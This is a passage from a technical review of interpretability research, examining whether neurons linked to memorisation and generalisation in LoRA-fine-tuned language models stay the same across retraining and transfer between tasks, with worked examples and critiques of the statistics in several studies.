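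The weights are nearly orthogonal because each run starts A at different random values. An update BA responds only to the input directions in A, and Ying and colleagues found that A changes little during training. Suppose the same ideal change to a weight matrix would suit two runs, but each run can make only the part that falls within its own r random directions. If the matrix has d inputs, the cosine between the two updates will be about r/d. With the rank and width in the memorisation study, this is 8/3,072, or about 0.003. The cosine should therefore be near zero even when both runs are learning the same thing.

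The updates can still have similar effects because a layer's real inputs don't vary independently. For example, a layer might have two inputs that are always equal in the data. One update adds the first input to the layer's output, with weights (1, 0), and another adds the second, with weights (0, 1). The cosine between these updates is 0, but on the input (3, 3) both add 3. They would differ on (1, 3), which never occurs. Comparing the weights counts every possible input equally, including those the model never receives.

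Agreement also rises with depth, but more slowly than it would if each layer added independent noise that later averaged out. Under that assumption, agreement would reach 0.82 to 0.87 by layer 8, but the measured values are 0.43 to 0.54. Agreement likely rises because training rewards only the final prediction, so two runs can differ in the early layers as long as they end with similar results.

The most direct evidence for shared coordinates comes from the readout, the trained weights that turn the hidden state into predicted brain activity. Ying and colleagues paired adapters with readouts trained alongside a different seed's adapter. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by only 0.0012, from about 0.320. A readout assigns its weights to particular coordinates, so the correlation would almost certainly have fallen much more if the adapters had rotated the hidden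 state as separately pretrained models do.

If the adapters in the memorisation study behave similarly, neurons in deep layers should respond in much the same way after retraining, and neurons in early layers less so. This would help the attributions transfer, because the largest mean differences in that study were in deep layers. But a high cosine similarity between whole hidden states doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked neurons are the same, since a few strongly affected coordinates can dominate the score. All 15 adapters were also trained on the same data, so the agreement could come from the data as well as from the frozen model.

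### Does the difference come from the base model or the adapter?

Huang and colleagues tried to locate the difference between memorisation and generalisation more directly. In every layer, they computed the mean difference (NMD) separately for the frozen part of the query and value outputs (Wx) and for the part the adapter adds. On both tasks, the large values were overwhelmingly in the frozen part. They conclude that the behaviour signals "originate in the pretrained base model" and persist through fine-tuning.

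The measurement can't support that conclusion. The frozen part may have larger differences simply because its output is larger. The researchers also do not describe switching the adapters off, so the input x presumably already included the effects of adapters in earlier layers.

A two-layer example shows both problems. The model receives two numbers, u and v. On the first prompt, which it answers from memory, u = 2 and v = 0. On the second, which it answers by working the answer out, u = 2 and v = 1. In layer 1, the frozen weights pass on u but not v, and the adapter adds 0.2v, so the layer outputs 2.0 on the first prompt and 2.2 on the second. In layer 2, the frozen weight is 5, so it contributes 10 on the first prompt and 11 on the second. The adapter's weight is 0.1, so it contributes 0.20 and 0.22.

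Without the adapter in layer 1, there would have been no difference between the prompts in layer 2. Both the frozen part and the adapter in layer 2 rise by 10% between the prompts. The frozen part accounts for 98% of the mean difference (1.0, compared with 0.02 for the adapter) only because its weight is 50 times larger.

In a second model, the frozen weights of layer 1 pass on u + 0.2v by themselves, and the adapter in layer 1 adds nothing. Layer 2 receives the same input as in the first model.

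| Mean difference | Adapter creates it | Frozen weights create it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, frozen part | 0 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, adapter part | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 2, frozen part | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 2, adapter part | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Layer 2, frozen part, with all adapters off | 0 | 1.0 |

The models give identical measurements in layer 2 until someone switches the adapters off. In this example, layer 1 measurements would also distinguish them, but that probably won't work for the real model. The paired prompts differ only in the order of earlier statements or numbers, so they end in the same token. If the researchers read the query and value outputs at that token, the first layer's frozen part receives the same input on both prompts and its mean difference is zero. From the second layer on, an adapter may already have affected every input.

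Even the size of the adapter's part is uncertain. With the study's settings of α = 32 and r = 8, the model multiplies BAx by 4 before adding it to Wx. It is unclear from the paper whether the reported adapter values include this factor; if they don't, they are four times too small. Adapter updates can also be large relative to the frozen weights. In the brain-encoding study, the largest singular value of an update (the most it can stretch any input) was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix.

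The deciding test, which requires no training, is to run the frozen model on the same pairs of prompts with the adapters off, keep the labels from the adapted model's answers, and compute the mean differences again. If the differences disappear, the adapters created them, and if they remain, the frozen model already treats the two groups of prompts differently. In that case, the difference would have to be something about the prompts, such as the position of the relevant statement, that tips the adapted model towards one kind of answer. It could not be memorisation, because the frozen model has never learned the random strings or the colours tied to each name.

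Researchers could also swap in the retrained adapter, label the prompts by its answers, and check whether the same neurons show the same mean differences. This would show whether the pattern depends on one particular adapter, but it would not show that the pattern comes from the frozen model, since two adapters trained on the same data could both create it. Huang and colleagues report neither test.

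Another limitation is that this analysis covers the outputs of the query and value matrices, while the steering experiments shifted coordinates of the layers' outputs. As the researchers acknowledge, the analysis can therefore only suggest where the signals originate. Their retraining test remains the better evidence that the steered neurons keep working after retraining, but it doesn't show whether those neurons distinguished the two behaviours before fine-tuning.

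### Neurons that persist because the whole model depends on them

Even if the adapter-off test traced some neurons' mean differences to the frozen model, those neurons might have no particular connection with memorisation. Like the 3 neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 7 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports, they might persist through fine-tuning simply because the model can't work without them.

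The method behind these findings adds noise to the input, ranks neurons by how much their activity changes, and masks them from the top down until perplexity rises tenfold. It selected the same neurons for any text of more than ten tokens, in all five languages tested. These neurons were in the same places in fine-tuned models and models trained by reinforcement learning. Masking them reduced both models' scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, programming, factual questions and other skills.

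A researcher who had fine-tuned one of these models for arithmetic could find that masking the 3 or 7 neurons destroys its arithmetic, then retrain the adapter and get the same result. It would still be wrong to conclude that the model has neurons specific to arithmetic.

Testing neurons one at a time might not expose the mistake. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model in the memorisation study, has four such neurons. Masking any one raises perplexity from 13.5 to at most 13.7, and masking any three raises it to at most 30.2, but masking all four raises it to about 387,000. To rule out this kind of dependence, researchers therefore have to ablate the selected neurons together and measure performance on unrelated tasks.

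*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports similar "keystone neurons", identified by their consistently high activity across many kinds of task. Removing a very small subset of them makes the model collapse, and pretraining largely determines which neurons they are. The paper also finds that fine-tuning only these neurons improves performance on a task about as much as fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes more. Neurons that matter for every task can therefore also be effective ones to fine-tune for a single task. A study that compares a model before and after fine-tuning might correctly find that such a neuron changed, and find this under every seed, even though the neuron isn't specific to the new behaviour.

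Persistence alone is thus weak evidence that a neuron is linked specifically to one behaviour. Neurons that every behaviour depends on are the most likely to persist, because fine-tuning that disrupted them would ruin the model.

### What happens when the weights keep moving

Neurons can also lose their roles without a change of seed. Wilam tracked 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" or a list comprehension, in OpenCoder-1.5B through two trillion tokens of pretraining. For each construct, Wilam selected the 5% of hidden units (7,373 of 147,456) whose activity rose most when the construct appeared in its normal role, compared with the same word in, say, a comment.

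Some turnover in such lists comes from the choice of prompts, so Wilam scored every checkpoint with two separately generated sets of prompts. The two selections shared about 84% of neurons, so about 16% differed by chance. Near the end of pretraining, turnover over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps was about 30 percentage points higher than this, which means nearly half of a typical list was replaced. None of the 169 lists had settled by the last checkpoint.

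The model's behaviour settled much earlier. In 16 constructs, the grammar determines what comes next at certain points, such as the colon after a loop's header, and the model's error at those points mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training. In the final pretrained model, removing the neurons selected at the end of pretraining raised the error by a median of 0.40 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss) more than removing random neurons did. Removing the neurons selected at the 4% mark (84 billion tokens) raised it by only 0.14 nats more than random removal, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so their effect couldn't be distinguished from that of a random set.

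The old neurons may still have had an effect. The comparison covered only 14 constructs, the interval only just includes zero, and removing the old neurons did more damage than removing random neurons did on average for 10 of the 14. There is stronger evidence that the old neurons had become less important, because removing them had less effect than removing the current ones for 11 of the 14. The study covers only one training run of one model.

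Wilam also found that 57% of the neurons that left a construct's list returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were also off the list at the time. A construct seems to have a lasting pool of neurons that can serve it, with different ones in use at different times. If fine-tuning draws on such pools, two adapters could use different neurons that are equally able to change the model's behaviour.

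McCann found a comparable drift in the coordinates of the hidden state. Between an early and the final checkpoint of a single Pythia-70m run, the fitted rotation had a distance of 16.8, which implies an average match of 0.72 between same-numbered coordinates, compared with 0.0006 for separate seeds. Even so, an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint failed on the other until McCann corrected for the rotation.

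All checkpoints of a pretraining run share their starting weights and neuron numbering, just as two adapters share a base model. The main difference is that pretraining keeps changing every weight, whereas LoRA freezes nearly all of them. This suggests that a shared starting point is not enough to keep neurons in the same roles over long training, and that freezing weights helps. But pretraining also lasts far longer than a typical fine-tuning run and covers far more varied data.

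Fine-tuning the same base model with several seeds, both with LoRA and with all weights trainable, would separate the effect of the frozen weights from that of the shared starting point. Both methods would use the same data and number of steps. If neurons selected in one run worked in runs with other seeds only under LoRA, the frozen weights would be responsible. If they worked equally well under both methods, the shared starting point would be enough for runs of that length.

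## Do neurons found on one task work on another?

If a model has a general mechanism for memorisation, neurons that control it on one task should also control it on another. Retraining an adapter on the same data can't test this, so Huang and colleagues took the neurons they had found on addition and shifted them in the model trained on inference, then did the reverse. Their results are much weaker evidence for stability across tasks than across retraining, though they conclude that the links between neurons and behaviours are stable across both.

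### Swapping neurons between addition and inference

The two tasks share little beyond the choice between memorising and generalising, so neurons that steered the model on both would have to represent something more abstract than colours or sums.

| Task and source of the neurons | Steered towards | Generalised | Memorised | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, with addition neurons | Generalisation | 65.9% | 29.3% | 4.8% |
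| | Memorisation | 63.2% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| | Random shifts | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Addition, with inference neurons | Generalisation | 15.4% | 69.2% | 15.4% |
| | Memorisation | 87.0% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| | Random shifts | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Steering with neurons found on addition succeeded on inference in 65.9% of cases towards generalisation and 22.8% towards memorisation. Steering with inference neurons succeeded on addition in 15.4% and 9.3% of cases, respectively. Huang and colleagues say that even the inference neurons have a "weak but non-trivial steering capacity", because they beat the random baseline. But that baseline again turned every output into "Other", so beating it is little evidence that the neurons can steer addition.

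The smallest numbers of prompts that fit these percentages are 41, 57, 13 and 54. The first three match the totals reconstructed for the original adapters on their own tasks, so the researchers probably used the same adapters and prompts here. If so, the 66.7% success rate for addition neurons on their own task was more likely 36 of 54 than a smaller count such as 2 of 3. Using the four totals, the 95% intervals for the success rates are 51–78%, 14–35%, 4–42% and 4–20%.

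The 9.3% success rate (5 of 54) is also about what one might see without any steering. In the GPT-2 models, swapping the first two numbers in the prompt changed the kind of answer in about 8.5% of addition cases. LLaMA may be more or less sensitive to such a swap, but without a similar comparison, the 5 successes don't show that steering worked.

### Did the shifts push the answers in a direction?

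The 65.9% looks much better, and it equals the success rate of inference's own neurons. However, the rest of the table makes it hard to interpret. The prompts that the researchers steered towards generalisation had all received memorised answers before, and those they steered towards memorisation had all received worked-out answers. After the shift, the two groups received worked-out answers at nearly the same rate, 65.9% and 63.2% respectively.

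Partial steering could produce this result, if the shift pushes every answer in the intended direction but succeeds on only two thirds of the memorised prompts and a quarter of the others. So could an undirected disturbance, if it makes the model give the worked-out answer about two thirds of the time, whatever it had answered before.

Shifting random neurons by the amounts used for the inference task switched 73.2% of memorised answers to generalisation, which is some evidence for the second explanation. The best evidence for partial steering is that addition's neurons switched 22.8% of answers to memorisation, while the random neurons switched only 1.8%. But the random neurons were not shifted by the amounts used for addition, and shifts of a different size might switch more answers to memorisation.

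Applying both signs of the shift to both groups of prompts would separate the explanations. At a fixed strength, changing the target behaviour only reverses the sign of each shift, and the researchers applied one sign to the memorised prompts and the opposite sign to the others. If the direction of the shift matters, reversing it on the 41 memorised prompts should leave nearly all of them memorised. If the shift is only a disturbance, about 27 of the 41 should switch to generalisation again.

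Without that experiment, a rough substitute is to compare the share of worked-out answers after steering in each direction. Perfect steering would give a difference of +100 points, and a shift with no effect would give −100, because each group would keep its original answers. A disturbance that erased the original answer would give about 0, but so could partial steering.

| Task | Neurons and adapter | Generalised when steered towards generalisation | Generalised when steered towards memorisation | Difference |
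|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Own neurons, original adapter | 65.9% | 19.3% | +46.6 |
| | Own neurons, retrained adapter | 62.5% | 38.1% | +24.4 |
| | Addition neurons | 65.9% | 63.2% | +2.7 |
| Addition | Own neurons, original adapter | 92.3% | 0% | +92.3 |
| | Own neurons, retrained adapter | 77.1% | 40.7% | +36.4 |
| | Inference neurons | 15.4% | 87.0% | −71.6 |

By this measure, steering is weaker after retraining but still has a clear direction. After a change of task, it loses that direction on inference and leaves most answers on addition unchanged.

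### Why did the two directions differ?

Huang and colleagues suggest that addition is the more structurally constrained task, so its neurons specialise more clearly in memorisation or generalisation and transfer better. Neurons found on the inference task may be less specific to the behaviour. They don't test this hypothesis. It also assumes that the addition neurons transferred, but the results don't show whether they did.

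The sizes of the shifts may matter more. Each shift depends on the mean difference measured on the source task, and the two tasks seem to have different scales. The researchers settled on a strength of 5 for inference shifts on the inference task and 1 for addition shifts on the addition task. The table would fit if the inference shifts are too small to change most of the addition model's answers, and the addition shifts are large enough to disturb the inference model. Scaling both sets of shifts to the same size, relative to normal activity in each layer, would test this.

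Depth is another possible explanation. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by a factor of 2.5 reduced the fluency of generated poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, while changing poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. The paper's explanation is that a change in layer 8 affects everything computed later, but the arithmetic is already finished by layer 21. Huang and colleagues choose neurons from all layers at once, so they could check whether the addition neurons are in earlier layers than the inference neurons.

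Depth doesn't always predict which task suffers, though. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies that steer a model at each token using sparse autoencoder features. A policy trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, acted on layer 24 and lowered accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems from 41.3% to 31.0%. A policy trained on GSM8K acted earlier, on layer 20, and barely changed accuracy on MMLU (52.1% to 52.2%).

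The paper takes this as a sign that the GSM8K policy had not learned a shortcut such as a bias towards numbers, because such a bias should have disrupted MMLU as well. By the same reasoning, the MMLU policy may have learned one, since a habit of favouring answer letters would hurt on problems that need a number. One-way transfer may therefore reflect a quirk of one dataset rather than a difference in how clearly the neurons specialise.

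### Units that recur, and units that are specific

The swap covers two tasks and one pair of adapters. Li and Subramani studied the relation between neurons and tasks more broadly, in five pretrained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B, the base model in the memorisation study. They did not fine-tune the models, so their results concern what pretraining produces.

The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the easy and challenging sets of ARC (multiple-choice science questions), multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model completes sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name.

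They call the top-scoring 10% of units for an example its circuit, Cᵢ, and the units that recur in at least half of the examples the task's circuit, S. Reuse is the average share of Cᵢ that belongs to S:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Reuse can be measured for neurons (hidden units) or for whole components, meaning attention heads and entire feed-forward blocks. Under integrated gradients, median reuse was about 4% for neurons and 88.6% for components. Neuron reuse fell below 2% when a neuron had to appear in 75% of examples instead of half, and it was practically zero at 85%.

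On addition in Llama-3.2-3B, each example's circuit has about 22,900 neurons, and the task's circuit has about 916. Even an example that used all 916 would have a reuse of only 4%. Chance would still produce far fewer recurring neurons, because if each example's neurons were chosen at random, almost none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. A small set of neurons therefore matters across many sums, but most of the neurons that matter for one sum don't matter consistently for others.

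To find out whether the core matters, Li and Subramani set it to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of units can hurt a model, so they also removed random units from outside the circuit, equal in number and with the same mix of heads and blocks. They define necessity as

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) / original accuracy

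If a model scores 100% normally, 90% with random neurons removed and 40% with the circuit removed, the necessity is 0.5. The random neurons match the circuit's in number and type but not in layer, so some of the difference could come from which layers the circuit's neurons are in.

The researchers also computed a specificity gap to detect circuits that every task needs. This gap is the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it lost when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks.

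| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Components recur within a task but aren't specific to it. Under integrated gradients, the component circuits for pairs of different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. The model has only 28 such blocks, so removing the shared set deletes half of them, which would probably ruin performance on any task. One of the three shared heads directs about 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and seems to do nothing task-specific.

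Neuron circuits, by contrast, overlapped little between tasks. The Jaccard index was at most 0.19 for any two tasks, except the two sets of science questions (0.35 to 0.56). In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shared an average of 51 neurons with another task's circuit, while random sets of the same sizes would share about nine. The tasks therefore have some neurons in common, but not many.

The specificity gap compares circuits of different sizes, which is a weakness. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the colour question contains about 6,900 neurons, while the other five average about 1,200, so size may explain part of that task's gap. But size can't explain the result for addition. Removing addition's roughly 850 neurons eliminated all of the model's accuracy on sums, while removing the other circuits did much less damage, although they were nearly three times as large on average. Even on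 the tasks with a clear gap in this model, removing another task's neurons eliminated 26% to 31% of accuracy.

### What this means for reusable neurons

It is easy to find large parts of a model that seem to be reused for some behaviour. Whole feed-forward blocks recur across examples, but they would do so for almost any behaviour. Some hidden units are specific to the task, but only a few of these recur from one example to the next, and hardly any recur across tasks.

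The units that do recur may also have little effect on the answer. In the name-completion task, removing the neurons common to most examples left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani followed up with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features common to most examples again had no effect, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

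The memorisation study is partly protected against this because its paired prompts share a template, so neurons that respond only to the template should have no mean difference. Low reuse doesn't prevent steering, since Huang and colleagues averaged over thousands of pairs and needed only neurons with some consistent tendency. But a successful shift doesn't mean those neurons account for most of the computation on any particular prompt.

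The two studies also count different things as neurons. Each coordinate of a layer's output in Llama-3.2-3B combines contributions from 8,192 hidden units, so coordinates might recur more often and be less specific than hidden units. No one seems to have applied Li and Subramani's measures to coordinates. If coordinates behave like hidden units, the weak effect of inference neurons on addition is expected.

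Low reuse is a bigger problem for methods that select neurons from a few prompts. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) select neurons using five multiple-choice questions per task. They ask each question three times with the options in a different order, and discard neurons that help on some questions and hurt on others. This reduces the influence of lucky guesses. They then test the neurons on 100 other questions. This shows whether the effect extends beyond the original five questions, but not whether they would have found the same neurons with a different five.

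### Does shared neurons mean shared skill?

Earlier work had suggested a closer connection between neuron overlap and transfer. Two studies argued that language models contain neurons for particular tasks. In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) located such neurons for eight tasks by focusing on the most important tokens, and changed the model's performance by inhibiting or amplifying those neurons. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) also asked whether tasks that share more neurons generalise better to each other.

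Leng and Xiong define a neuron as a column of either feed-forward matrix and score it by multiplying its output by the gradient of the loss. They selected the top 10% for each of twelve datasets. In Llama-2-7b, switching off these neurons reduced average classification accuracy from 87.7% to 76.0%, while switching off random neurons reduced it to 84.8%. Switching off one task's neurons affected that task more than the others, which is consistent with Li and Subramani's later result.

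Leng and Xiong then fine-tuned only the selected neurons on three classification tasks and tested the model on three others. As they trained a larger share of neurons, the overlap with the test tasks' neurons grew and accuracy rose. The number of trained neurons also grew, so in another version they fixed that number and varied the overlap. With 10% of neurons trained, raising the overlap from 10% to 100% increased accuracy from 80.2% to 82.2%. With 50% trained, accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.6%.

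Overlap therefore made a difference of about 2 points. The model averaged 52.4% on the same three test tasks without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with very little overlap produced nearly all of the improvement. That is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, in which training a random 10% of neurons improved classification by only 1.5 points. A random 10% would include about a tenth of a task's neurons, which is not very different from the lowest overlap tested.

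Overlap also didn't guarantee transfer. Training on classification didn't improve text generation, even when the neurons for the two kinds of task overlapped by 83.5%. Two tasks may combine the same neurons in different ways, which can't be seen from a count of shared neurons. Leng and Xiong also report that the similarity of two tasks' neuron weights correlates strongly with generalisation, with coefficients from 0.79 to 0.97. But each coefficient comes from only six models, three trained on classification and three on generation. A gap between those two groups could produce a high correlation even if similarity and generalisation were unrelated within each group.

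### Neurons for a language

Languages offer another test, because the same task can be given in several languages. Suppose a model has learned from English examples alone to judge whether one sentence follows from another. If it has neurons specific to Hindi, activating them might help it do the same in Hindi.

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral Nemo (12B). Its main selection method measures how often each neuron is active in each language, rescales these rates p to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p. Neurons with low entropy count as language-specific. With two languages, a neuron with rescaled rates of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, and one that is equally active in both has 0.69.

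The researchers trained the models on English examples, then tested them in another language with that language's neurons set to their average activity on Wikipedia articles in the same language. In Llama 3.1, accuracy on the sentence task went from 80.5% to 79.5% for Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% for Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% for Urdu. On a Chinese question-answering task, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10% with these neurons but rose to 61% with neurons chosen by a second method. The two methods selected largely different neurons, and neither consistently improved results.

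Fine-tuning the language neurons didn't help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. The comparison is limited because the researchers also trained the attention layers and the classification head every time. The model could have learned the task in those parts, leaving the selected neurons with little to add.

The intervention was also cruder than the one in the memorisation study, which added a shift to each neuron's activation and so preserved its variation across tokens. Overwriting the activation with a constant removes that variation. Mondal and colleagues attribute the failure to neurons that serve several functions at once, which is plausible, but a gentler intervention might have done less harm.

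Removing language neurons has clearer effects than boosting them. Setting them to zero made the models noticeably worse at predicting text in some languages, though task accuracy often changed little. *CRANE* tested whether such neurons keep their function after further training. It selected them in the base version of Llama 2 7B and masked the same ones in the chat version. This still reduced the chat model's performance in the target language, most clearly in Vietnamese, and did so more than masking neurons chosen by activity alone. The neurons therefore kept part of their function through a much larger change than retraining an adapter with a new seed. But even if a model needs certain neurons for a language, they may not be useful for transferring a skill into that language.

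### Larger comparisons in 2026

More recent studies compare more tasks at once, but some of their overlap figures need to be checked against chance. *SelectInfer* (2026), a method for running models on small devices, selects the 40% most active neurons for each task. Different batches of prompts from one dataset shared 58.6% to 69.5% of these neurons, and different tasks shared 24% to 26%. The overlap between tasks is no higher than random sets would give, although the paper interprets it as partial reuse. Two random sets of 40% would have a Jaccard index of 25%, and if overlap means the share of one set found in the other, chance gives 40%.

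*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) does use a chance baseline, but it is very easy to beat. The paper selects the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and looks for neurons on all seven lists. If the lists were independent, the probability of a given neuron appearing on all of them would be 0.005⁷, or about 8 in 10¹⁷. A single shared neuron is therefore enough to rule out independence, but the lists may overlap only because some neurons are influential on any text. To address this, the paper deletes the shared neurons from each list, which in some models leaves neurons that are more specific to the task. Huang and colleagues could likewise remove the neurons that rank highly on both addition and inference, then test which of the remaining ones still steer the model.

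*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the best evidence that neurons transfer between tasks. It covers 46 tasks and six models, and tests every pair of tasks by removing the neurons found on one and measuring accuracy on the other. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain, and by much less when they did not. Removing neurons found on one language task reduced accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks outside language. Without the language neurons, models made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly, while removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

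So neurons can matter for tasks other than the one they were found on, at least when the tasks are related. If tasks within a domain also share a format, some of this transfer could come from the format, although the difference in errors suggests that format doesn't explain all of it. The domains are kinds of subject matter, whereas memorisation and generalisation are behaviours that can occur in any domain.

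A closer parallel is hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict hallucinations from the activity of selected neurons. Its measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hallucination higher than a random correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five models, the average was 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563 in other domains. Transfer between law and science was better, at 0.698 and 0.722. Predicting a behaviour is a different test from steering it, and the classifier's weights might fail to transfer even where the neurons would. Still, the signal for what looks like a single behaviour was mostly specific to the domain, and the neurons for memorising colours and number strings may also be specific to their tasks.

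## Is it the neurons that recur, or the directions they form together?

Overlap measures consider each neuron separately, checking whether it appears on both lists. But steering adds up the contributions of many neurons, and different sets of contributions can have the same sum. Two adapters could therefore rely on different neurons and still push the hidden state in the same direction.

### How different neurons can form the same vector

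Suppose four hidden units in a feed-forward block are all more active when the model generalises than when it memorises. Their activities rise and fall together, so their scores are nearly tied, and small differences between runs determine which two rank highest. Each active unit adds its own vector to the hidden state.

| Unit | Vector it adds |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| B | (1, −0.5, 0) |
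| C | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| D | (1, 0, −0.5) |

The first run selects units A and B, and the second selects C and D. The two selections share no units, so their Jaccard index is 0. But both pairs average to (1, 0, 0), so the cosine between the two steering vectors is 1. Averaging keeps what the units have in common and cancels the rest.

Real vectors won't cancel this neatly, but with enough of them they don't need to. Suppose each run selects n units, the two sets share none, all the vectors have the same length, and any two have a cosine of ρ. The cosine between the two averages is then

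nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, this is 0.67 for eight units per run and 0.96 for 100. A high cosine is therefore easier to get than it looks. If all the units in a layer share a small component unrelated to the behaviour, averages of randomly chosen units will also have a high cosine.

The neurons in the memorisation study, by contrast, are coordinates of a layer's output. Each coordinate is a separate direction, so shifts to two sets with no coordinate in common always have a cosine of 0. Suppose four coordinates have mean differences of (1.00, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94) in the original adapter and (0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 1.01) in the retrained one. These vectors are almost the same, with a cosine of 0.999. If a researcher keeps only the top two coordinates each time, the shifts become (1.00, 0.98, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.99, 1.01), which are orthogonal. They could still have nearly the same effect. A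 later unit that weights all four coordinates by 1 would receive an extra 1.98 from one shift and 2.00 from the other.

Selecting the top neurons can thus hide agreement that is obvious in the full vectors. Huang and colleagues could check for this by comparing the two adapters' mean differences for all the coordinates in a layer before selecting any.

### New prompts, similar vectors

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, measured the agreement between parts and the agreement between sums in the same experiment. Their method uses sparse autoencoder features, and each feature has a direction that it adds to the rebuilt hidden state. They used ready-made autoencoders at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and connected a feature at one layer to a feature at the next if both were active on the same prompt and their directions had a cosine above 0.1. They then kept the 30 connections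 most specific to prompts showing the target behaviour rather than contrasting prompts. The steering vector at each layer is the average direction of the features in those connections.

To test stability, they drew the prompts again with two random seeds. The selected connections had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy (here, choosing the answer that matches the user's stated view). The steering vectors agreed much better, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.97. But the seeds changed only which prompts were analyzed, not the model or the autoencoders, so the result is not evidence about retraining.

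Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to averaging, but a simpler explanation for part of it is that the measures use different scales. If two feature sets of equal size have a Jaccard index of J and all their features are orthogonal, the cosine between their averages is 2J/(1 + J). A Jaccard index of 0.77 would therefore give a cosine of 0.87 even if the features outside the overlap had nothing in common.

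The table applies this formula to their results. It also includes further comparisons with the vector from the original prompts. In some of these, only the contrasting prompts differed.

| Comparison | Behaviour | Jaccard, connections | Jaccard, features | Cosine from shared features alone | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two redraws with each other | Toxicity | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
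| | Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Two redraws with the original | Toxicity | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| New contrasting prompts, same source | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Contrasting prompts from web text | Toxicity | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

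In all but the first row, the vectors are more similar than their shared features can explain, so different features probably formed similar vectors. The headline cosines are somewhat high, though. The first four rows seem to come from the same two redraws, since their reported steering effects and perplexities are identical. The redraws were more similar to each other than to the original.

The last row gives a rough idea of how high a cosine can be without meaning anything. With web text as the contrast, the method found nothing useful for sycophancy and steering had no effect, but the vector had a cosine of 0.35 with the original. New contrasting prompts from the original source gave a cosine of 0.45, only slightly higher, and reduced sycophantic answers by 1.4 percentage points instead of 7.0. For this behaviour, the direction can depend on which contrasting prompts the researchers draw.

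Toxicity fell by a similar amount in both redraws, but this is weak evidence for a stable direction because toxicity is easy to reduce. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B with a random projection, steering still lowered the toxicity score by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method at the same strength, but the random version failed on sycophancy.

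### New dictionaries, similar subspaces

CircuitSteer relies on one fixed set of autoencoders, and a new set might contain different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested how much an autoencoder's features depend on its seed. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from the same layer of GPT-2, without retraining GPT-2 itself. All 96 used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

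Each autoencoder has 16,384 features. A feature counts as recurring in another autoencoder if its cosine similarity with some feature there is at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. More training lowered the share of these rarely recurring features, but it levelled off at around 8%.

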